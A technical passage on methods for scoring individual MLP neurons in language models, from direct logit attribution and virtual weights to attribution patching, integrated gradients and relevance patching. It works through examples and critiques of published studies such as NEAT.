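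The cancellation is much greater over a whole model. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scored every MLP neuron in Llama-7B by a related measure, the increase in a word's log-probability. For questions whose answer is a language, the positive scores summed to 77.4 and all the scores to 2.5, so the negative scores must have summed to about −75. The top 100 neurons had a combined score of 6.4, which is more than twice the net total but only 8 percent of the positive total. Anyone who claims that a set of neurons "accounts for" a percentage of an outcome therefore needs to specify which total they used.

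Because the output weights are fixed, a neuron's average score over examples is the dot product $w_{\text{out}} \cdot d$ times the average of $a/s$. A neuron whose activation is +2 on half the examples and −2 on the other half will have an average score of about zero, even though it affects the outcome on every example. Averaging absolute scores would reveal such a neuron but lose the direction of its effect.

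Scores for several target words also add up, which means that a list of words is equivalent to a single direction:

$$\sum_{w \in W} a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_w) = a\; w_{\text{out}} \cdot \sum_{w \in W} u_w$$

If we add up the logit changes, a neuron that raises the logit of "bonjour" by 2 and lowers that of "merci" by 2 scores zero for French. If we add absolute values instead, it scores 4, but so does a neuron that lowers both logits by 2. Subtracting the average unembedding vector of a comparison list, such as English words of similar frequency, also helps. Otherwise a neuron that raises every logit equally, which changes no probability, would get a high score for French.

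### An example with three neurons

The remaining calculations use another invented network, whose neurons A, B and C are unrelated to those in the example about capitals. A and B are in layer 1 and C is in layer 2. C's only input is B, and C's activation is ReLU(1.5 × B's activation). All three neurons are active at the token where the model makes its prediction, the normalisation divides by 1, and nothing else contributes to the outcome.

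| Neuron | Activation with the concept | Activation without it | Readout | Score with the concept | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Outcome | | | | 9 | 4 |

The scores add up to the outcome whether or not the input contains the concept. On inputs that contain it, A ranks first, although it writes just as much when the concept is absent. B ranks last on those inputs, although C would not activate without it.

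### Reading output weights as words

To see what a neuron writes without choosing a concept first, we can take the dot product of its output weights with every unembedding vector and look at the highest-scoring words. Geva and colleagues call each dot product a word's static score, because it is the same on every input, and call the neuron's activation the dynamic coefficient. They call the output weights "value vectors". One neuron in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top words. A neuron with a negative activation promotes the lowest-scoring words instead.

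To find out how often such lists make sense, they sampled ten neurons per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 words for each neuron and marked any pattern that at least four words shared. In GPT-2, 37 percent of the words fitted a pattern, and in WikiLM 55 percent did. For random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, the figures were 16 percent for GPT-2 and 23 percent for WikiLM, so chance accounts for a good part of the patterns people see in these lists. But patterns of meaning were much rarer in the random lists. In GPT-2, only 4 percent of the words from random vectors fitted one, compared with 25 percent for real neurons.

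The same exercise on the output of whole MLP blocks, excluding patterns of stopwords and punctuation, gave 12 percent in GPT-2 and 20 percent in WikiLM. This supports scoring neurons separately instead of a block's output as a whole.

Geva and colleagues also used these lists to change what GPT-2 writes. They picked ten neurons whose top words included "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they did the same with ten other neurons, drawn at random from those whose word lists an automatic toxicity grader had rated harmless, the share fell only to 52.7 percent. So the direction in which a neuron writes can predict what happens when we force it to be active. The experiment provides no evidence that GPT-2 uses these neurons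 to avoid toxic text when no one intervenes.

### Norms, cosines and log-probabilities

Some published scores look like the weight-and-activation score but leave out the concept. The most common is $\lvert a \rvert \times \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$, the length of the vector that a neuron adds to the stream, which measures how much the neuron writes regardless of subject. Geva and colleagues used it to choose which neurons to examine in each layer, and found that the top ten, 0.24 percent of a layer, typically supplied around 5 percent of the summed lengths. The score is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be useless as a score for French because it would be the same for German.

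Cosine similarity has the opposite problem. It includes the concept but leaves out the length of the output weights:

$$\cos(w_{\text{out}}, d) = \frac{w_{\text{out}} \cdot d}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

If $d$ has length 1, a neuron with output weights of length 4 and a cosine of 0.25 has a dot product of 1, while one with output weights of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of 0.45. The second neuron is more specific to the concept, but at equal activations the first changes the outcome more than twice as much. Clement Neo, whose team studied how a language model chooses between "a" and "an", chose the dot product because it is the neuron's effect on the logits.

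The dot product alone is also flawed, because large activations may offset a neuron's short output weights. Neo suggested multiplying the dot product by the average of the squared input weights to correct for this. When activations are available, multiplying by the activation is better, since it already reflects the size of the input weights. Multiplying the activation by the cosine is a mistake, because doubling the input weights and halving the output weights would double the result without changing what the model computes.

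Yu and Ananiadou score a neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of a word $w$. They take the residual stream $x$ just before the neuron's block writes to it, add the neuron's output $v = a\,w_{\text{out}}$, and convert both versions directly into probabilities as if no later layers existed. The increase works out as

$$\log p(w \mid x+v) - \log p(w \mid x) = u_w \cdot v \;-\; \log \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, e^{u_k \cdot v}$$

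Without normalisation, the first term is the ordinary weight-and-activation score for $w$. The second term corrects for the neuron's effect on every other word. When $v$ is small, it is close to the neuron's average score over the vocabulary, weighted by each word's current probability. The method therefore compares $w$ with every other word, whereas a logit difference compares it with only one.

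They illustrate the need for this with a vocabulary of four words, whose logits before the neuron writes are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises the first word's probability from 0.03 to 0.20. It lowers the fourth word's from 0.64 to 0.53, even though it added 1 to that word's logit.

To compare scores, they used each one to pick ten MLP neurons per sentence, set those neurons' weights to zero, and then measured the probability of the correct answer. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, and each correct answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. In the table, "rank" is the answer's position in the neuron's word list.

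| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT-2 Large, probability of answer (%) | Llama-7B, probability of answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Activation size, $\lvert a \rvert$ | 8.6 | 22.9 |
| Length of output weights, $\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ | 7.1 | 21.3 |
| $\lvert a \rvert \times \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ | 8.1 | 22.6 |
| 1/rank | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| $\lvert a \rvert$/rank | 4.0 | 13.0 |
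| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Increase in probability | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4 | 9.2 |

Removing the neurons with the largest activations made the correct answer slightly more likely, presumably because some of them were making other answers more likely. Every score that combined the activation with the answer did far better. The last three scores differ little by comparison, so including the answer matters much more than the exact formula.

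Scoring by probability selected neurons almost entirely from layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, while the two log-probability scores selected them from layer 17 onwards. To explain this difference, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the vector entering the first layer to the final residual stream. The answer's log-probability rose fairly steadily over the first 40 steps, but its probability rose mainly over the last 20. A neuron in the middle layers can therefore add a lot to the log-probability while hardly changing the probability. Using raw probabilities to find where a model stores a concept will bias the results towards the last layers.

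### Scoring what a neuron writes for a later unit

The concept direction doesn't have to come from the unembedding. If we use the input weights of a later neuron instead, the score measures how much the earlier neuron contributes to activating it. For a source neuron $s$ and a later target neuron $t$ at the same token, with the normalisation before $t$ held fixed,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(w_{\text{out},s} \cdot w_{\text{in},t})$$

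with the dot product divided by whatever that normalisation divides by. In the three-neuron example, B's output weights have a dot product of 1.5 with C's input weights, so B contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to C and A contributes nothing. A gated target neuron needs two such scores, one for each of its input vectors, because its activation is the product of two dot products.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a method on this idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replaced the MLP neurons with features, the units of a second network trained to imitate the MLP blocks with few units active at a time. They note that the method also works with plain MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they then recorded each head's attention pattern and held it fixed, along with the normalisation divisors. This makes every route from one feature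 to another linear, including routes through attention to other tokens. A feature's value before the nonlinearity is then exactly the sum of its bias and the amounts arriving at it.

Ameisen and colleagues prompted a model for an acronym with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoted features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and those promoted "DAG". The word "National" scored close to zero. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing the attention pattern, which the method can't detect because it holds attention fixed.

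The dot product $V_{st} = w_{\text{out},s} \cdot w_{\text{in},t}$ is called a virtual weight because it acts like a direct connection between two units that may be many layers apart. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so one table of virtual weights can describe connections across the whole model. But because millions of units share one residual stream, almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear link to games.

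Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two units behave on real text. They give two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and a target-weighted version (TWERA):

$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st} \qquad\qquad \text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Suppose that half of all inputs have the concept in the three-neuron example. The ERA from B to C is then (0.5 × 2) × 1.5 = 1.5, B's average contribution over all inputs. The TWERA is (0.5 × 6)/(0.5 × 3) × 1.5 = 3, B's contribution when C is active. Sorting by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable. But TWERA was also high for some pairs with tiny virtual weights, because they were often active together. It also handles inhibition badly. If one unit always silences another, the two are never active at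 once, so the TWERA is zero.

Yu and Ananiadou used the same dot product to find "query neurons", which help activate the units that write the answer. Setting 1,000 of these MLP neurons in the earlier layers to zero lowered the probability of the answer by 95 percent in both models, while doing the same to 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1 percent. When they read the query neurons' output weights as words, they could make sense of only a few. A score based on the answer's unembedding vector would have missed most of these neurons, despite their large effect on the answer.

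### NEAT, a score for whole concepts

The scores so far depend on the input, so a neuron that ranks high on one sentence may rank low on the next. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) tried to score neurons for a whole concept, such as hate speech, by compressing many examples into a single vector. Their method has five steps.

1. Run 2,000 hateful comments from Wikipedia through the model, average the last layer's vectors over all the tokens in each comment, and then average over the comments. The result is the concept vector.
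2. Feed this vector into the bottom of the model, as if it were the embedding of a single token, and record the residual stream at every layer.
3. At each layer, compute the block's output twice, once normally and once with one neuron's output weights set to zero.
4. Send both versions straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding, skipping all later layers, and convert them into probabilities.
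5. For each word on a list of hateful words, take the absolute change in log-probability, and add these up. The total is the neuron's score.

Of the three questions about a neuron, this score comes closest to addressing whether the neuron writes the concept. It doesn't test whether the neuron responds to hate speech, since there is no comparison with harmless text, or whether the model's behaviour depends on the neuron, since the later layers never run. It is in effect Yu and Ananiadou's score, computed on an artificial input and without the sign.

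Both changes may make the activations in step 2 quite unlike those on any hateful sentence. The last layer's vectors are in a form suited to predicting the next word, and the first layer isn't trained to process an average of thousands of them. The artificial input is also only one token long, so attention has no context to use.

Dropping the sign gives a neuron that suppresses hateful words the same high score as one that promotes them. It also gives high scores to neurons that have nothing to do with hate. Suppose the list has 50 words and a neuron strongly promotes "the". Probabilities must add up to 1, so every word on the list becomes less likely, and if each log-probability falls by 0.3, the neuron scores 15. A neuron that raises five hateful words by 2 each and leaves the others unchanged scores only 10. Kavuri and colleagues' version for gender avoids most of this problem because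 it subtracts the total for female words from the total for male words. If the lists are equally long, a change common to all words cancels.

NEAT takes less computation than ablating each neuron on each example, because its number of runs does not grow with the number of examples. But it still handles neurons one at a time, and GPT-2 Large has 184,320 MLP neurons. The plain weight-and-activation score covers all of them with one run per example.

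The hate speech evaluation used only ten sentences, which apparently came from the same 2,000 that Kavuri and colleagues used to find the neurons. They switched off the ten top-scoring neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the probability it gave to the correct last token of each sentence. The average was 0.000005, compared with 0.100 when they switched off ten neurons chosen by their effect on individual sentences, and 0.987 when they switched off the ten with the longest output weights.

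The result for NEAT is more extreme than it should be if the neurons were specific to hate. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a uniform random guess would give the correct one a probability of 0.00002, about four times what the altered model gave it. In all ten sentences, the correct token ranked between 10,000th and 20,000th. These tokens must have been very easy to predict, judging by the 0.987, and a working model would be unlikely to lose them just because it had lost the concept of hate. It seems more likely that switching off these neurons broke the model altogether. Kavuri and colleagues report no test on harmless sentences, which would have shown whether it did.

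NEAT's advantage over the sentence-based method is also less impressive than it looks. The sentence-based method's average probability of 0.100 and average log-probability of −10.9 are what we would expect if it had failed on one sentence and matched NEAT on the other nine.

Their results on gender are better evidence, because the outcome compares two sets of words. They gave the model short biographies and checked whether it put more probability on masculine or feminine words next. Switching off the single top "female" neuron reduced accuracy on women's biographies from 95 to 14 percent, while accuracy on men's fell only from 98.4 to 97.6 percent. Switching off the top "male" neuron reduced accuracy on men's from 98 to 69 percent. A single neuron can evidently change whether the model favors "he" or "she". As Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge, this suggests that the neurons link gender to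 pronouns in general, and do not merely store stereotypes.

They also tested the model on IndiBias, a set of 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes. The model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3 percent of pairs before they switched off 11 "male" neurons and 50.3 percent after, which they interpreted as a reduction in bias. A damaged model that chose at random would also score near 50 percent, so the result needs a check that the model can still handle ordinary text.

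### What the score leaves out

The score is a neuron's direct effect relative to a baseline of zero, so it leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output. They may amplify it, use it for something else or remove it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of removal in a four-layer model. An attention head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer then write roughly its negative, typically canceling about 90 percent of it. The first-layer head still gets high scores, because the score counts what it wrote and attributes the removal to the other heads. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this head scored well for "bottom" over "top". But its score hardly changed when they fed it unrelated text instead, so it can't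 have been using the prompt to choose between the words. The same test changed the scores of four other high-scoring heads a lot.

This is one head in one very small model, but the argument isn't specific to attention heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers. If the correct word is "top" for some prompts and "bottom" for others, and we always score the correct word against the wrong one, a constant push towards "bottom" averages out to zero.

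The score also ignores the neuron's effect on the final divisor. If removing a neuron changes the divisor from $s$ to $s'$ and later layers don't respond, the outcome falls by

$$\text{score} + \Big(d \cdot r - a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot d)\Big)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

In the three-neuron example, if removing A reduced the divisor from 1 to 0.9, the remaining 5 logits would become 5/0.9 ≈ 5.6, and the outcome would fall by 3.4 rather than by A's score of 4. The size of the error depends on everything the other components wrote, so even a neuron with a readout of zero can change the outcome.

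Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recalculated the divisor, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's score. The average gap was 49 percent of the average effect, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 66 percent. The gap may be smaller for a logit difference, because any part of the error common to both tokens cancels. They then replaced the divisors with constants and trained the model further to adapt it, after which the gap was exactly zero. The resulting model performs almost as well but is slightly different, so this method isn't an option for someone who has to explain the original.

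Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the normalisation's divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write largely in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, so their readout is close to zero for every word. But they increase the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less certain, while the order of its predictions barely changes. These neurons exist in several model families, and a ranking by weight-and-activation scores would miss them, whichever words it used. Baroni and colleagues found that entropy neurons were inactive in the models without normalisation.

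## Using gradients to estimate the effect of changing a neuron

The weight-and-activation score ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output, and measuring this by ablating neurons one by one takes too many runs. We can estimate it with gradients instead. The gradient of the outcome measure with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the outcome would change if the activation changed slightly and that change passed through every later layer. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds this rate for every neuron at every token in a single backward pass. Multiplying the rate by the size of the change we want to test gives an estimate of the neuron's total effect.

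### From a slope to an ablation estimate

Let $F(a)$ be the outcome as a function of one neuron's activation, with the prompt and everything upstream held fixed. If we approximate $F$ by a straight line through its value at the actual activation $a$, then for any reference value $a_{\text{ref}}$

$$F(a) - F(a_{\text{ref}}) \approx (a - a_{\text{ref}})\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

If the reference is zero, the right-hand side is activation × gradient, which estimates how much the outcome would fall if we set the neuron to zero.

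In the three-neuron example, raising B by 1 adds 1 to the outcome directly and another 1.5 through C. B's gradient is therefore 2.5 and its score is 2 × 2.5 = 5. Zeroing B also turns off C, so the outcome drops by 5, from 9 to 4, which matches the score. A and C don't affect any other neurons, so their gradients equal their readouts and their scores are still 4 and 3, which moves B from last to first.

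The estimate is exact only because the outcome is linear in B from B = 0 to B = 2. If C had a bias of −1.5, it would be active only when B exceeded 1. The gradient would still be 2.5 and the score still 5, but zeroing B would lower the outcome by only 3.5.

A gradient score can also be nonzero at earlier tokens, because gradients flow back through attention. A neuron that is active only at "France" can therefore get a nonzero score for the answer "Paris", which is impossible with direct logit attribution.

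### Using a counterfactual input as the reference

Attribution patching uses the same formula, but takes the reference value from a counterfactual input:

$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the counterfactual one. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many neurons the model has. Activation patching, which it approximates, needs one run for each neuron at each token. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. Some papers subtract the activations in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of every estimate.

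If the counterfactual input lacks the concept, A's activation is 8 on both inputs, so its score drops from 4 to 0. B and C keep their scores of 5 and 3.

The estimate can depend on which of the two runs supplies the gradient. On the input without the concept, B and C are both off. Software usually gives a ReLU a slope of zero at exactly zero, so B's gradient is only 1 and the estimated effect of setting B to 2 is 2. Actually setting B to 2 in that run would raise the outcome from 4 to 9, an increase of 5. Computing the gradient on both runs takes one extra backward pass, and a large gap between the two estimates is a sign that the straight-line approximation is poor.

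When they average over many pairs, Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

### Saturation

The straight-line approximation is least accurate where the outcome has flattened out. Suppose we measure a probability in the three-neuron example instead of a logit difference, so that the outcome is σ(9), where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is about 0.9999, and the slope there is only 0.00012, so B's score is 5 × 0.00012 ≈ 0.0006. But zeroing B lowers the probability to σ(4) ≈ 0.982, a drop of about 0.018, which is 29 times the score.

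On a single prompt this doesn't affect the ranking, because every neuron's gradient shrinks by the same factor. It can change the ranking when gradients are averaged over prompts, because the factor varies between prompts. The gradient of a probability $P$ is $P(1-P)$ times the gradient of its log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, so a prompt that the model answers with 99 percent confidence counts about 25 times less than one it answers with 50 percent confidence.

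This affects the scores published by Yamamoto and colleagues, who used activation × gradient to find their culture neurons, with the probability $P$ of the correct answer as the outcome. They also weighted each prompt by $P$, reasoning that confident answers should contain more reliable information. Multiplying this weight by the gradient's factor of $P(1-P)$ gives $P^2(1-P)$. This peaks at $P = 2/3$ and is 15 times smaller at $P = 0.99$, so the scores favour questions the model is only fairly sure about.

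A logit difference avoids this problem and is usually the better choice. For a single neuron on one prompt, however, the choice may make little difference. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared five outcome measures on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Attribution patching had an error of 40.9 percent for probability and 38.9 percent for a logit difference. Both errors are high because they measured the neurons before the nonlinearity. Most single neurons change the outcome too little for its curvature to matter much, but B has a larger effect because it supplies 5 of the 9 logits.

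Saturation also happens inside the network, where changing the outcome measure doesn't help. A later ReLU neuron that is switched off has a gradient of zero, even if a realistic change upstream would switch it on. Attention weights close to 0 or 1 have the same problem.

### Integrated gradients and its variants

Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient at one point with its average along the whole path from the reference value to the actual one:

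$$\text{IG} = (a - a_{\text{ref}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\Big|_{a_{\text{ref}} + \alpha(a - a_{\text{ref}})}\,d\alpha \;=\; F(a) - F(a_{\text{ref}})$$

The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, so IG along a neuron's own path gives the exact effect of ablating it, however curved $F$ is. For B's effect on the probability, the path includes the steep part of the curve near σ(4), and IG gives the correct 0.018.

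In practice, we approximate the integral with a finite number of points. The exact value for B is 0.0179. Using ten points at 10, 20, ..., 100 percent of the way along the path gives 0.0138, while using the midpoints of the ten intervals gives 0.0177. Arora and colleagues define their version with the first spacing, which is a poor choice for a saturated outcome.

The bigger problem is the amount of computation, since each neuron needs its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-step IG for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head would take only 1,024 forward passes and would give the exact effects. IG is therefore useful for ranking units only if many of them share a path. Arora and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this.

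| Method | What moves along the path | Neuron's score |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The model's input | At each step, gradient × the neuron's change in that step, summed |
| IG-inputs | The model's input | Average gradient × the neuron's total change |
| IG-activations | The neuron's activation | Average gradient × the neuron's total change |

Conductance is the most faithful extension of the original method. IG-inputs approximates it well only if the neuron's activation changes at a steady rate along the path. Suppose B stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 2, while A stays at 8. If the outcome is the logit difference, B's gradient is 1 in the first half, when C is off, and 2.5 in the second. Conductance uses only the gradient from the second half, when B changes, and gives 2 × 2.5 = 5. IG-inputs averages the gradient over both halves and gives 2 × 1.75 =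 3.5.

Conductance can differ from the effect of an ablation because the rest of the network also changes along the path. With the probability as the outcome, C's conductance is 0.0107. Zeroing C alone lowers the probability by only 0.0023, from σ(9) to σ(6), and IG-activations gives this smaller value. IG-activations takes less compute if all the neurons are moved at once, but then each neuron's score also depends on where the others are along the path, so it no longer equals the effect of changing that neuron alone.

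In one of the best-known applications, Dai and colleagues (2022) used IG to look for "knowledge neurons" that store facts in the language model BERT, then suppressed or amplified those neurons to check their role. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as an adaptation of conductance, but the path it describes runs from a reference activation to the actual one, which matches IG-activations. The name a paper uses may not match its method, so it is safer to check the formula.

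Many later studies dropped the integral to save computation. Onami and colleagues scored neurons in seven open-weight models by activation × gradient, again with a probability as the outcome, and suppressed the top 0.5 percent for each of seven tasks. Accuracy usually fell to almost zero. That is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test, so the altered models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The control, which suppressed random neurons, was also erratic. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the score on a set of Swiss law exams from 14.2 to 43.6 percent. The gradient score found neurons that these models need in order to answer, but the evidence that those neurons are specific to law is much weaker.

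### Relevance patching, rule by rule

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It uses the same formula as attribution patching but computes the gradient as if parts of the network were simpler. The forward pass doesn't change, so the activations are the model's real ones. The rules for this simplification come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method under this name. Arora and colleagues developed it independently and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons.

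RelP treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, as direct logit attribution does, so a neuron's score leaves out any effect the neuron has by changing the divisor. Some entropy neurons work by enlarging the residual stream, which increases the divisor. An ordinary gradient would include this effect, but RelP would mostly miss it.

**Attention weights.** An attention head outputs a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. RelP holds the weights fixed, so its scores include a neuron's effect on the information being averaged but not its effect on the weights. Neuron C in the example about capitals helps later layers find the country's name. If it does this by changing attention weights, RelP gives it a score of zero, even though its total effect is 4.0.

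**Activation slope.** GELU and Swish can both be written as $z \times g(z)$, where $g(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats $g(z)$ as a constant, which replaces the tangent to the curve with a line through the origin. At $z = -1.28$, Swish outputs −0.28, but its slope is zero because this is the lowest point of the curve. An ordinary gradient therefore assigns no effect to anything that feeds into the neuron. RelP uses a slope of $g(-1.28) = 0.22$, and −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28 is exactly the difference between this output and the output at $z = 0$. This makes the step exact for a reference of zero, but not for a counterfactual reference.

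**The half rule.** A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the same input. Once $g(z)$ is a constant, its activation is

$$a = g\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives one term for each factor:

$$x \cdot \nabla a = g\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x) + g\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) = 2a$$

The inputs therefore get twice as much credit as they should. The credit would double at every gated MLP during the backward pass, so a path through five of them would be counted 32 times. Halving the gradient at each multiplication restores the correct total. In a model without bias terms, such as Llama, applying all four rules makes the scores of a layer's inputs add up to the total score of its outputs. IG needs many backward passes to achieve this.

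The half rule can underestimate the effect of ablating a neuron. Suppose the two factors are 3 and 2, one upstream neuron supplies all of the 3, and another supplies all of the 2. Removing either neuron reduces the product from 6 to zero, so each has an effect of 6, which is what the ordinary gradient gives for both. The half rule gives each neuron 3, which divides the product sensibly between them but is only half the effect of ablating either one.

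### How accurate are the estimates?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and RelP on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped and measured the outcome as a logit difference. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the effects measured by activation patching.

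| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
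| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

The jump in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for GPT-2 Large is for the outputs of whole MLP blocks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over each output vector, so the experiment doesn't test whether either method ranks single neurons correctly. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method could get every effect wrong by the same factor and still get a correlation of 1. RelP did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, than on the others.

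They also didn't apply all four rules. They didn't freeze attention weights in any model, and the half rule doesn't apply to GPT-2 and Pythia because they have no gates. The improvement in those models must therefore come from the rules for normalisation and activation slope.

Replacing a whole block's output is a large change, and a linear estimate is more likely to be inaccurate for large changes. The estimate is more accurate for single neurons, provided that we measure them after the nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching for several kinds of component, mostly by swapping one token of a factual prompt for a random one. For neurons after the nonlinearity, the median error was 4.3 percent in Pythia-410M and 6.2 percent in Pythia-2.8B, compared with about 35 percent in both models for neurons before it. For MLP block outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was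 46 percent. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to measure neurons after the nonlinearity. This choice doesn't change the result of an ablation, but it avoids using a linear estimate for the neuron's own nonlinear function.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the component's own nonlinearity. But their results for neurons suggest the opposite, since moving the measurement past that nonlinearity removes most of the error. They also tried to correct the error using only the curvature of the activation function, which made it worse. However, the correction they describe leaves out the gradient of the outcome with respect to the neuron, so it could hardly have worked.

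A low median doesn't guarantee that the important units have accurate scores. On the five attention heads with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. The straight-line approximation can't explain all of this error, because ten-step IG along each head's own path should come close to the exact effect, yet it still had errors of 32 to 64 percent on factual prompts. Increasing the steps from 10 to 35 didn't help in Pythia-410M on indirect object identification. The rest of the error must come from something else in the comparison, perhaps a mismatch between the two procedures.

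### Using the scores to choose a set of neurons

Another way to judge a score is to keep only the units it ranks highest and see whether the model can still do the task. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with the first noun. They computed scores on 300 pairs of prompts per template and tested on 40 others. They set every unit outside the chosen set to its average and measured how much of the original logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, replacing only the chosen units, to see whether the other units could do the task without them.

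They found the hundredfold gap between MLP neurons and entries of the blocks' outputs using IG scores. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost completely, and replacing them removed almost all of it. The same neuron at two token positions counts twice here. The gap also appeared in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers scored neurons against zero instead of a counterfactual prompt. The result with zero is useful because for many behaviours nobody can write neat pairs of prompts.

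These results probably explain some of the earlier pessimism about neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of Pythia-70M's behaviour on similar sentences, whereas about 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of it. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of this kind treated the entries of block outputs as neurons. In their own tests, MLP neurons scored by RelP did about as well as sparse autoencoder features.

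RelP outperformed IG in almost all of the comparisons while using one backward pass instead of ten. IG is in principle the more accurate estimate of a single neuron's effect, but the test changes thousands of neurons at once, and the neurons with the largest individual effects don't necessarily make up the best set. The agreement experiments compare RelP only with IG, so they don't show whether plain attribution patching would have done as well.

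Arora and colleagues did make that comparison on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which scores the connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The benchmark builds circuits of many sizes and averages the gap between each circuit's performance and the full model's, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Average over five tasks, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 |
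| Attribution patching on connections | 0.08 |
| The same with IG-inputs | 0.10 |
| The same with IG-activations | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.08 |

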